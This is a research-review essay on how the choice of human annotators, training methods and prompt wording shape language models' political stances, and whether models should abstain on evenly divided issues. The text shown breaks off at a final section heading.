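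*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger survey, with 15,000 participants from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose among four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values (for example, traditional and secular ones), one was balanced, and one was a language model's default reply. Each prompt therefore received about 5,000 choices, or 1,000 per country if the national samples were equal. The prompts cover ordinary chatbot uses, such as travel advice, so they test conflicts of values more than positions on policy.

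With those choices, a researcher could repeatedly draw two separate panels of 100 Americans and count how often they favoured opposite values, then do the same with one American panel and one Indian panel. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Comparing panels from the same country would mostly confirm what random sampling predicts. It would be more useful to learn how many prompts divide people almost evenly, and how much the answer changes between countries.

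Zhang and colleagues also found a reason why changing the annotators sometimes can't change a model's stance. Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling repeatedly from a model, and those answers tend to express similar values. Across 21 models, a set of four sampled answers included one with traditional values only 15 percent of the time on average. Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60 percent. Without such a step, annotators never see both sides of many value-laden questions, so even annotators with very different views would leave the model's stance roughly where it was in the reference model.

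## Training experiments that vary whose opinions are used

Researchers can avoid this problem by supplying both sides of each question and varying how often each side wins. Two groups did this in autumn 2026 using American survey answers: Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, and Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. Both found that the mix of opinions in the training data strongly affected the models' stances. Neither tested a change as small as 49 to 51 percent.

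### Eleven mixes of two groups' answers

Liu and colleagues took their questions from OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that Pew Research Center asked its American panel between 2017 and 2021. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who never went to college, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers lay on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for the party comparison. A language model rewrote half of these in 25 ways each, producing 2,500 training examples. The researchers attached either the Democratic or the Republican answer to each example, varying the Democratic share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten points.

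They trained three base models (models that have only been pretrained) of seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. All training began with a supervised stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. One version ended there, and the others added direct preference optimization (DPO), group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO has the model write several answers to a question and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. When there were several stages, the last used the uneven mix and the earlier ones used a balanced mix.

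The agreement score is the share of questions on which the model's likeliest answer matches the Democrats' most common answer, leaving out answers that match neither party. The amplification score measures how much further from 50 percent the agreement score lies than the mix does. These are the results for Llama on the party questions that its training covered:

| Training stages | Agreement at a 40% mix | At 50% | At 60% | Average amplification |
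|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26% | 51% | 72% | 13.8 points |
| Supervised, DPO | 24% | 53% | 75% | 17.9 points |
| Supervised, GRPO | 24% | 47% | 70% | 11.4 points |
| Supervised, GRPO, DPO | 25% | 40–60% | 77% | 17.3 points |

Near an even mix, each extra percentage point in the mix moved the agreement score by roughly 2.5 points. The last column shows the average over the eight uneven mixes from 10 to 90 percent, which can be at most 25 points. Across all models, group comparisons and training sequences, this average was positive in 44 of 45 cases. It also stayed positive when the researchers added five times as many general-knowledge examples to the supervised stage.

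Running GRPO after DPO produced the least amplification. Llama's average amplification was only 0.2 points, and a mix of 80 percent Democratic answers gave an agreement score of 74 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model's output so predictable that the answers it generates during GRPO are nearly all alike. These answers would earn the same reward, leaving GRPO little to reinforce.

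### What an average near one half can hide

An agreement score of 51 percent could come from a model that is undecided on every question, or from one that firmly takes the Democratic side on 51 of 100 questions and the Republican side on the other 49.

Liu and colleagues also measured confidence, on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty). After training on a balanced mix, average confidence was below 0.25 with supervised training alone, about 0.7 when DPO was added, and over 0.9 when GRPO was added after DPO. On a question with two options, a model with a confidence of 0.7 gives one answer about 95 percent of the time. So the models trained with DPO were balanced across the whole set of questions but strongly favored one answer on many individual questions.

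The way the researchers mixed the answers may explain some of this. They report the mix for the training set as a whole and do not say whether they also balanced it within each question. Each question had 25 rewritten versions, an odd number, so an exact balance within a question was impossible. If they assigned the answers at random, one party would typically have led by about four examples on any given question, or 58% to 42%. A training set that was balanced overall would then have had a fairly clear majority on a typical question, Democratic about half the time and Republican the other half.

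This also affects how to read the table. A model that always sided with the majority of a question's 25 examples would have an agreement score of 100 percent if exactly 15 of the 25 were Democratic on every question. If the researchers scattered the same total number of Democratic answers at random across the questions, about 15 percent of the questions would have a Republican majority, and the score would be about 85 percent. The smooth rise from 40 to 60 percent could therefore be an average of many abrupt switches on single questions. It doesn't show how the stance on one question changes with that question's support share, which is what the amplification formula predicts.

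A simple follow-up would be to reshuffle the answers in the balanced training set, retrain the model, and count the questions on which its stance flips. The overall score would barely change, but up to half of the stances could flip.

### Questions outside the training data

Liu and colleagues also tested the half of the questions that they had left out of training. Agreement still followed the mix, mostly between 30 and 70 percent, and levelled off beyond that range. Average amplification was negative in 43 of 45 cases. The researchers then compared pairs of models that they had picked for leaning opposite ways. The average gap in agreement was 63 points on the questions used in training and 29 points on those left out.

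Some of the gap may have little to do with opinions, because the models apparently learned to prefer certain option numbers. When the researchers listed the options in reverse order, agreement with the Democrats usually fell as the Democratic share of the training data rose. On a scale from "very" to "not at all", a habit of picking low numbers can look like an opinion, but the same numbers express the opposite opinion when the scale is reversed. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, especially in models trained with DPO or GRPO.

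Having the models reason before answering removed most of the amplification. In these runs, the training examples included a short chain of reasoning that another model had written to support the given answer, and the trained model wrote its own reasoning before choosing. Agreement then followed the mix almost one for one. But confidence was close to 1 at every mix, so the models still took a firm side on each question after reasoning. The researchers generated the reasoning without randomness. In ordinary use, a chatbot may reason differently each time, so its side could change from one conversation to the next.

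### How much the random seed matters

Liu and colleagues repeated the party experiment with three random seeds and the same training examples to see how much the seed alone changes a model. The standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds was typically 1 to 8 points, depending on the model and the training stages. It was lowest, at 1 to 2 points, when DPO directly followed supervised training.

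Those figures describe an average over 100 questions, which can vary little even if many individual answers change. If a coin toss decided every answer, the average would have a standard deviation of 5 points. A variation of 2 points is what we'd expect if the seed picked the side at random on about 16 questions and the other answers never changed. The paper doesn't report how many individual answers flipped between seeds.

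Research on cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a choice is framed, provides only indirect evidence about political stances. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two models on the same instructions, with three seeds each, and measured 32 biases. Some biases were steady across seeds, while others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. In more than two-thirds of cases, combining the three seeds gave the same direction of bias as the original developer's version of the model, or a difference too small to be significant. They also swapped the two models' instruction data and found that the biases depended more on the base model than on the instructions.

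### What a balanced mix does to an existing lean

Liu and colleagues also tested models that already leaned one way. They created these leans by giving eleven copies of Llama supervised training on the eleven party mixes, and then trained each copy again on every mix.

A second round of supervised training largely erased each copy's earlier lean. Wherever a copy started, it became evenly divided when the new mix was somewhere between 40 and 60 percent Democratic. DPO on a balanced mix left each copy close to where it had started. Under DPO, a copy that had always given Republican answers needed about 70 percent Democratic preferences to become evenly divided. The formula predicts this pull toward the reference model.

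GRPO could shift a model's stance even less. The copy that always gave Republican answers stayed on the Republican side even when all of the feedback was Democratic. GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model generates, and this copy presumably almost never generated a Democratic one.

Models without a lean were easier to sway with a prompt. In one test, the researchers told a model that most people, or most researchers, gave the opposing answer, or simply mentioned that answer. On average, this flipped 21 percent of the answers of copies trained to be balanced at both stages, and practically none of the answers of copies that leaned Republican at both stages. But further training on forty examples of opposing answers to other questions flipped 27 percent of the balanced copies' answers and even 20 percent of the Republican-leaning copies' answers.

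A political lean can also spread from one model to another. Small models picked up a little of a trained model's lean when they learned from its answers to non-political questions about general knowledge, language and maths. Those taught by models with opposite leans ended up an average of 1.5 to 5.6 points apart. A developer that trains a model on another model's output could therefore give it a lean that none of the developer's own annotators expressed.

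### Feedback from opposite parties

Törnberg and colleagues tested whether companies with politically different users would end up with politically different models. They chose 500 OpinionQA questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagreed most and had a model write eight answers to each. Fifty simulated users per question then gave feedback, each preferring the answer most popular in their own party and rejecting the least popular. These users were 90 percent Democrats in one training run and 90 percent Republicans in the other. Both runs used DPO with a penalty strength of 0.1.

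The researchers then asked the twins 160 new questions with large partisan gaps. On average over five pairs of runs, the twins gave different answers to 40.9 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1 percent for Mistral-7B.

Those differences may not all come from the opinions in the feedback. Two models trained separately on the same 90-10 mix would also disagree on some questions, because their simulated users and training runs would differ by chance. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train such a pair, so it is unknown how much of Mistral's 12.1 percent is due to politics.

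The direction of the differences is firmer evidence. For each answer a model chose, the researchers subtracted the answer's support among Republicans from its support among Democrats. In all 15 pairs, the twin trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that leaned more Democratic on average. Chance differences would favour either party equally often, so all five pairs for any one type of model would lean this way only once in 32 tries, and all 15 pairs about once in 33,000. When the prompt was worded differently, the twins still disagreed, but the political direction of their differences was weaker for GPT-OSS.

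A side experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, comes close to supplying the missing comparison. The researchers gradually replaced each twin's partisan feedback with feedback drawn from the whole survey population:

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

In the last row, the twins learned from separate samples of the same population. Their 3.8 percent disagreement, or about six questions, is a rough estimate of how often twins disagree when the underlying opinions are the same. The estimate comes from a single pair of runs. It may also be too low for real panels, because simulated users from the same group all ranked the options alike, while real people in a party often disagree.

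Real audiences are probably less lopsided than 90-10. Törnberg and colleagues draw on their earlier experiment, in which Democrats and Republicans chose between AI models and earned money for accurate answers. The parties' choices differed by 19.9 points. In a simple market with two models and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, that gap would give each model an audience divided about 60-40. If we treat the whole population as evenly divided between the parties, the 75 percent row is roughly comparable, and the twins in that row differed on 10 percent of the questions.

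Raising the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50, while keeping the same bias in the user pool, increased disagreement between the twin models from 20.6 to 32.9 percent. This is consistent with a larger sample reproducing the pool's bias more reliably, although more users also meant more training.

The effect could extend to subjects the feedback never covered. When the researchers removed a policy area from training, the Qwen2.5-1.5B twins still disagreed on 39.8 percent of questions in that area, and the political direction held in every run. Mistral showed a steady political effect mainly on economic policy and welfare, the area closest to health insurance. So dropping the health insurance comparisons from a training set might not keep the annotators' politics out of the model's answer.

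In another experiment, Törnberg and colleagues trained models on an even mix of Democratic and Republican preferences, with each example naming the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19 to 24 percent of new questions, compared with 3 to 4 percent for Qwen. A developer who tested Mistral only on questions that didn't mention the user's party would have missed this difference.

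### Why ordinary preference data change so little

However, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that preference training mostly doesn't shift a model's politics. They followed four Llama and Qwen models through supervised training and then preference training. At many points during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

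Supervised training set the stances quickly. When one Llama model trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, its neutral share on immigration rose by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Much of WildChat's neutrality came from the earlier chatbot's refusals. The same model became more supportive of immigration when it trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. Neither dataset was designed to teach political views.

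Preference training on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, then changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the shifts minimal, which slightly understates them, since one method made answers on climate action 27 points more supportive. But most of the movement was from neutral to supportive answers. The two answers in a typical training pair took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style, so a preference for one gave the model little information about which side to take.

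To check this explanation, the researchers built 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing answer. DPO now had a large effect. On abortion, it raised one Llama model's share of supportive responses by 84 points when the labels favoured supportive answers, and its share of opposing responses by 90 points when they favoured opposing answers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains against a separate reward model, moved the same stance by at most one point.

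Bhatia and colleagues report that a smaller β made PPO move stances further, as the formula predicts, but made DPO move them less. One possible reason is that these runs stopped before reaching the optimum the formula describes.

These findings suggest that a new panel of annotators would not routinely flip a model's stances. With ordinary comparison data, a new panel would mostly differ in its taste in style, and the model would keep the stances it had already learned. The people who write or select the supervised training examples may influence those stances more than the annotators do.

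Differences in the strength of the political signal can reconcile the three studies. Liu and colleagues trained on examples that nearly all expressed a political or social opinion. Törnberg and colleagues used the most partisan questions they could find. When they trained for one pass instead of two and cut the learning rate by two-thirds, disagreement between twins was only 3.1 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3.8 percent for Mistral. UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF contained only a faint signal about stances. A change of panel can therefore flip a stance most easily where a developer collects many comparisons between opposing answers and trains heavily on them, as a developer deliberately seeking public input on controversial issues would.

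### Testing a change from 49 to 51 percent

Experiments that use ten-point steps or 90-10 contrasts do not test whether a model flips when support moves from 49 to 51 percent. If agreement in the experiment by Liu and colleagues rose in a straight line between the 40 and 60 percent mixes, a two-point change in support would raise it by about 5 points, a net change of five questions in 100. But the rise could be much steeper near 50 percent, and some questions could flip in opposite directions and cancel out. With 25 examples per question, support on a single question can change only in steps of 4 points, so comparing 49 with 51 percent would require at least 100 examples per question.

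Such a test could start with 100 two-sided questions on which the public divides almost evenly. For each question, researchers would write many pairs of opposing answers of similar length and quality. They could simulate panels by drawing individual respondents from existing surveys, instead of treating each party as unanimous, and then train pairs of models that differ in only one respect:

| What differs between the two models | What their disagreement would measure |
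|---|---|
| Only the random seed | Noise from training |
| A new panel from the same pool, and the seed | Noise from training plus the luck of the draw |
| Support of 51% instead of 49% on each question | The effect of reversing a two-point margin |
| The pool | The effect of recruiting different kinds of people |

In the third comparison, answer A should gain support on half of the questions and lose it on the other half. The overall political balance of the data then stays the same, so any flips must come from the changes to individual questions. The researchers should also alternate the order of the answers so that a preference for the first option isn't mistaken for an opinion.

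They would then ask each model each question about 200 times in separate conversations, sometimes requiring a one-word choice and sometimes allowing a free answer. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and an evenly split reference model, the predicted change in stance, from 40 to 60 percent, is about four times the sampling error on a single question. Repeating the training with several seeds per condition would show whether the change is also larger than the random variation between training runs.

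The most informative comparison would be between the second row and the first. If new panels caused no more flips than new seeds, hiring more annotators would do little to stabilize the model's stances. If new panels of 100 people reversed nearly half of the stances while new seeds reversed few, the choice of annotators would be determining which side the model takes. Researchers should repeat the test with the political pairs making up all, a tenth and a hundredth of the training data, because the effect may well disappear when such pairs are as rare as they are in ordinary preference data.

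## What tests of released models show

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model on a second panel, so they test it by asking it questions. Released models mostly give the same answer when asked the same question again. Their answers change more often when the question's wording, language or order of options changes, or when the user argues back. Models from competing companies also often take the same side, which would rarely happen if chance differences between panels determined their stances.

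### Asking the same question again

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), researchers asked a model each question 33 times, 21 times with the options in one order and 12 times in the other. For 82.7 percent of question-model pairs, all 33 answers were the same. A model that gave the rarer answer 5 percent of the time would give 33 identical answers on fewer than one question in five.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for eight models that each took the same questionnaires ten times. On one questionnaire, which 5,171 people had also answered, scores varied less between runs of the same model than between models. The people differed from one another more than the models did.

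Some models are less steady than others. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested models by having them answer ten times as the same survey respondent, with randomness set low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on another.

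A model that answers consistently might still have taken a different stance if it had been trained on a different panel's votes. With a small enough penalty strength, training can turn even a 51-49 vote into a stance that hardly ever varies.

### Rewording the question and reordering the options

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them international disputes. They worded each question three ways and took the majority answer as the model's stance. Models' answers conflicted across wordings in 42 of the 216 model-issue pairs. Eight of the nine models gave conflicting answers on whether India or Pakistan is justified in the Kashmir dispute, while none did on whether women should have equal rights.

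Wording may not cause all of these conflicts. Alali and colleagues tested each wording only once per model, at a setting that encourages varied replies. If a model had a 90 percent chance of giving one answer and a 10 percent chance of giving the other, whatever the wording, its three answers would still conflict 27 percent of the time.

They then altered the prompts in four further ways and compared each new majority answer with the original one.

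| Change to the prompt | Changed stances | Combinations tested | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an argument for the other side | 45 | 216 | 21% |
| Adds arguments for both sides | 37 | 216 | 17% |
| Reverses the question | 27 | 216 | 13% |
| Translates the question | 30 | 126 | 24% |

In 118 of the 216 combinations, the stance stayed the same under every variation tested. Mistral-7B, a small, old model, accounts for 30 of the 139 stance changes, compared with 12 for GPT-5 and 7 for Grok-3-mini. Some of the reversed questions were not true opposites. For example, "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" became "Are the Israelis entitled to their land?", and a person could consistently say yes to both.

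The order of the options matters too. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested models on 19 issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as nuclear power and the legal status of sex work. The models answered on a five-point scale from one position to the other. Their answers were often incoherent, and they leaned towards whichever position came last.

The effect of option order varies with the model and the answer format. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, GPT-5-mini leaned about 16 points towards the first option when it restated its view in its own words, but 23 points towards the last when it had to say yes or no. A single correction for order therefore won't work, and researchers need to test both orders every time. Averages can also hide the effect. According to *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), using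 one fixed order changed a model's overall abstention rate on a test of social bias by only 0.2 points, but the position of the options alone decided whether it answered or abstained on 7.8 percent of the items.

### Models that stand in for voters

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) found larger order effects in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, a study of policy choices in Chile. They used data from 1,991 Chilean adults who had each made 20 choices between two policy proposals. They told Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models a person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale, and had the models choose between the same pairs of proposals that person had seen.

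Swapping the two proposals changed 17 to 31 percent of the models' choices in Chile, and 12 to 30 percent in repeats of the study with French and Brazilian adults. Stating which end of the scale meant "left" changed 28 percent of one model's choices in Chile, 22 percent in Brazil and 21 percent in France. The models ran with randomness turned off, so repeating the same question would have revealed almost none of this instability.

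The simulated people also varied far less than the real ones. When the researchers placed everyone on a two-dimensional map according to their choices, the variance among the simulated people was between 0.4 and 10.5 percent of the variance among the real people. Some of this difference is unavoidable when a model is given only three facts about each person. But the models also predicted individuals poorly. In the main Chilean test, the best model matched a person's actual choice 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

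These choices are guesses about other people, so they don't show the models' own stances. They matter more to a developer who wants to replace a human panel with simulated annotators. The simulated panel could be nearly unanimous on an issue that divides people evenly, and adding more simulated annotators would not fix this.

### Stances that appear only when a test demands one

Nikolaev found that models rarely chose the midpoint of the scale. But the midpoint meant indifference, and models could not use the scale to set out both sides.

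Neutral replies are common when models write freely. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had four models write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues. Between 43 and 67 percent of the replies were neutral, depending on the model, the language and whether the issue concerned the United States or China. This study and the multiple-choice study used different issues and models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Still, a multiple-choice test probably exaggerates how often ordinary users encounter a definite stance.

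Changing the test format can also make a steady view look unstable. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared models' multiple-choice answers with their open-ended replies to politicians' social media posts. Two annotators examined 30 cases in which the methods disagreed, making 90 assessments. They found three labelling errors and 22 replies that agreed or disagreed only weakly. A hedged "mostly yes" can count as support in one format and as neutrality in another, even if the model's view has not changed. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) attributes a bias in models' yes-or-no verdicts to the format of the question, not to a change in moral judgement.

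Forced-choice tests are still useful because some users demand a one-word answer. Researchers should also let the model write freely to learn what most users see.

### Changing the language

Lim and Röttger gave each model 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, with its randomness turned off. On issues concerning China, the language changed the balance of opinion considerably:

| Model | English: favourable | English: critical | Chinese: favourable | Chinese: critical |
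|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 33% | 31% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3 | 12% | 40% | 22% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 34% | 38% | 15% |
| Qwen-3 | 13% | 27% | 39% | 11% |

The non-neutral replies of three of the four models were mostly critical in English and mostly favourable in Chinese. Across all 60 issues, the language of the prompt made slightly more difference than whether the developer was American or Chinese. The average effect was 0.066 for language and 0.056 for developer, on a measure where zero means identical distributions of stances.

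Alali and colleagues found that, in disputes between countries with different languages, models changed sides between the two languages in 36.7 percent of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

These reversals follow a pattern, so they resemble the effect of changing the annotator pool more than chance differences between panels drawn from the same pool. A model trained on Turkish writing learns mostly from people who favour Turkey's claim. A larger panel of English-speaking annotators would not remove that influence.

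### Arguing with the model

A short argument can reverse a model's stance. In a test by Alali and colleagues, GPT-5 first answered that demands for democracy were the main cause of the Arab Spring, but after a brief counterargument it answered that they were not.

*PReSS* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) tested the stability of 12 open models' stances on 19 economic statements. The researchers showed each model every statement on its own, with a supporting argument, and with a counterargument, and called a stance stable if neither argument changed it. About 49 percent of the 228 combinations of model and statement were unstable. The models were small or old, and the researchers had trained three of them to lean right. The counterargument also came with a negated version of the statement, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would look unstable even if the argument had no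 effect.

Kabir and colleagues then checked whether varied answers predict instability. They sampled 20 replies to each statement and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. When one stable and one unstable stance from the same model were compared, the unstable one had more varied replies 54 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so for some models this method is barely better than guessing.

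In an experiment that used preference training to move three models to the right, about 60 percent of the unstable stances became stable right-leaning ones. Stable left-leaning stances changed this way much less often. Arguing with a model before retraining it may therefore show researchers which stances new preference data would most easily change.

Longer conversations don't necessarily cause larger shifts. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in four-stage role-play scenarios, and no model's overall political score moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale. But an overall score can stay stable while stances on individual issues shift in opposite directions.

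### From one version to the next

Few studies put the same questions to several releases of one product. Alali and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 were the only pair of models to take the same side on all 24 issues. A developer can thus replace a model with a new one that takes the same stances.

Other properties have changed sharply between releases. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares how Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July responded to the same scripted conversations about abortion. Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberal and conservative users, whereas Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. The comparison was possible only because the researcher had saved the earlier conversations, since nobody can query Grok 3 any more.

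*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores models on how evenly they treat requests from opposite political sides. GPT-5 scored 64.7 percent, GPT-5.2 43.0 percent and GPT-5.5 57.2 percent. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 67.5 percent and Grok 4.3 scored 48.4 percent. Later releases do not steadily become more consistent by this measure, which covers even-handedness rather than which side a model takes.

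A product can also change between releases. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes a project that asks models the same questions every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 began refusing more questions about abortion. Its refusal rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler suspect that such changes may reflect company policy but say their data cannot prove it.

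An outsider usually can't tell why a stance changed. The developer might have hired different annotators, added training data, rewritten its rules for political topics or started from another base model. It might also have edited the instructions that accompany every conversation, or the filters that screen questions and replies, without retraining the model. A chatbot's answers can also vary because it searches the web or remembers its users. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) leaves open whether changes during the campaign came from model updates, safeguards or outside events. Only the developer could test the effect of the annotators alone, by repeating a training run with new annotators and changing nothing else.

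### Do models waver where the public is divided?

If close votes among annotators caused much of the instability, models' stances should change most on questions that divide the public evenly. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing how often current models switch sides with how much support each side gets in polls.

Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this directly in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*. They compared the spread of people's answers to 38 opinion questions from Pew surveys with eight measures of uncertainty in small Llama and Mistral models. Only three measures had a correlation of at least 0.3 with human disagreement in most of the models. A combination of several measures reached a correlation of about 0.5 on questions not used in the fitting, which would explain roughly a quarter of the variation in human disagreement.

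This evidence is weak for two reasons. With 38 questions, a correlation of 0.3 or stronger, in either direction, would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, and the researchers tried many combinations of measure and model. Their measure of human disagreement also tends to rise with the number of answer options. Models may be less certain on questions with more options too, which would create a correlation even if how evenly people divide had no effect on them.

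*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) reports that models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions on the uncontroversial topics, but GPT-4o was only about 17 percent more consistent. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that when models label texts, their labels also differ more from one another on texts that human readers disagree about.

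*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) asked three models the same 500 legal questions, 20 times each. All three gave unstable answers to only 24 of them. This suggests that instability doesn't mainly reflect how close a question is, because the models would then have been unstable on many of the same questions.

How consistently a model answers may depend more on whether an issue has a clear party label than on whether the public is evenly split. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that 41 models gave ideologically consistent answers to 46 American policy questions, but their answers scattered on bills and court cases, where the text rarely shows which side is liberal and which is conservative. Health insurance divides the public almost evenly, but the parties' positions are well known, so a model with a general political lean could answer the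 health care question very consistently.

A better test would use several hundred two-option poll questions with known support shares. Researchers would ask each model every question about 50 times, with the options in both orders and the question worded several ways, and repeat this with each new release. If chance in who was on the panel were the main cause of flips between releases, they would occur mostly on questions where support is near 50-50, go to the left about as often as to the right, and affect different issues at different companies. Flips mostly in one direction would suggest a new rule or a different mix of data.

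### When competing models take the same side

Nikolaev found that models largely agreed with one another on the issues where they took a stance. In the study by Alali and colleagues, all nine models took the same side on 11 of the 24 issues when asked directly. (The paper's introduction gives the number as eight, but its results table shows 11.) The eight models in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* were unanimous in every run on 53 of 119 positions.

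If each model's side were decided by an independent coin toss, nine models would all agree on a given issue only once in 256 times, and eight models would be unanimous on about one position out of 119. But human opinion is not closely divided on many of these questions, such as equal rights for women, so agreement among all nine models on that issue needs no special explanation.

Agreement among models is more informative on issues where human opinion is divided. *MillStone* (2025), a test of nine models, lists controversial issues on which all nine leaned the same way. On the death penalty, which divides Americans fairly evenly, the models were 82 percent against. If they had been independent panels drawn from an evenly split public, some would have leaned the other way.

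Models could lean the same way because all developers use the same web text, because they hire from similar annotator pools, or because one company's model was trained on another's output. The models might also be responding to the same arguments or evidence, so agreement alone doesn't show that they are mistaken. But it does make chance an unlikely explanation, and hiring a second panel of annotators from the same pool probably wouldn't change such a stance.

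## Declining to take a side

If a developer can't be sure which side a model will end up on, it can have the model take none. The argument for doing so on evenly split issues runs as follows:

1. Accidents of sampling decide which side the model takes.
2. The side that a widely used model takes can move public opinion.
3. Accidents should not move public opinion in this way.
4. So the model should not take a side.

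Abstention here means not favouring a side. A model that abstains on health insurance can still explain how each system works, what it costs and why people support it. Refusing to discuss the subject is an extreme form of abstention and much harder to defend.

### Does sampling decide the side?

An even split in human opinion can carry over to a model's stance when a developer collects many comparisons between opposing answers from an evenly split pool of raters. It is doubtful that this happens in released models, because ordinary preference data rarely compare answers from opposing political sides, and competing models often take the same side.

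Defenders of abstention can reply by extending their argument to any case where a model's side came from something that has no bearing on who is right. Suppose nine models all oppose the death penalty because they learned from the same web pages. Their stance didn't depend on which annotators were chosen, but the political mix of people who write on the web is not a reason to oppose the death penalty either. This reasoning fails if a model reached its view by weighing the arguments and would reach the same view after training on other annotator panels and other text. A developer can test the effect of changing panels by retraining, but can hardly replace the web as a source of training text.

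### How far a chatbot can move opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to argue for a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the four commercial models in the last experiment moved agreement by 8.6 to 11.8 points. A month after an earlier experiment, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

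Conversation worked better than reading. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than a 200-word message it had written, an advantage of 41 percent, which puts the effect of the message alone at about 7 points. (These are points on an agreement scale, so a shift of 10 does not mean that 10 percent of people changed sides.)

All these models had instructions to persuade. A chatbot that leans slightly towards private insurance while explaining what a deductible is would presumably shift opinion much less, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of its effect. Still, two findings suggest that a model could persuade without being told to. The most effective strategy, supplying facts and evidence, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. An answer meant only to inform could have a similar but smaller effect if most of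 its facts supported one side. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, so a generic answer given to millions of people would be almost as persuasive as a tailored one.

The effect also depends on how strong the model's stance is. If a model argues for A in a fraction x of conversations and for B in the rest, and both arguments are equally persuasive, its net push towards A is 2x − 1 times that of a model that always argues for A. Arguing for A in 51 percent of conversations gives 2 percent of the full push, 60 percent gives 20 percent, and 98 percent gives 96 percent. A narrow majority that arose by chance among annotators would therefore hardly move public opinion if the model merely reproduced it, but it matters when training amplifies it.

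Metaxa and Engler cite a March 2026 poll in which 39 percent of Americans said they had used AI to understand politics, if only rarely. Suppose a passing lean has a tenth of the effect of deliberate persuasion, or one point, and 40 percent of that effect lasts a month. The tenth is a guess. If everyone in that 39 percent asked about health insurance and got answers leaning the same way, average agreement across the public would still be shifted by about 0.16 points a month later. Far fewer people would ask about any one issue, though some would ask more than once. The shift is small, but it would go in the same direction for everyone who asked, and the two sides on this issue are only two points apart.

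### Is accidental influence worse than other influence?

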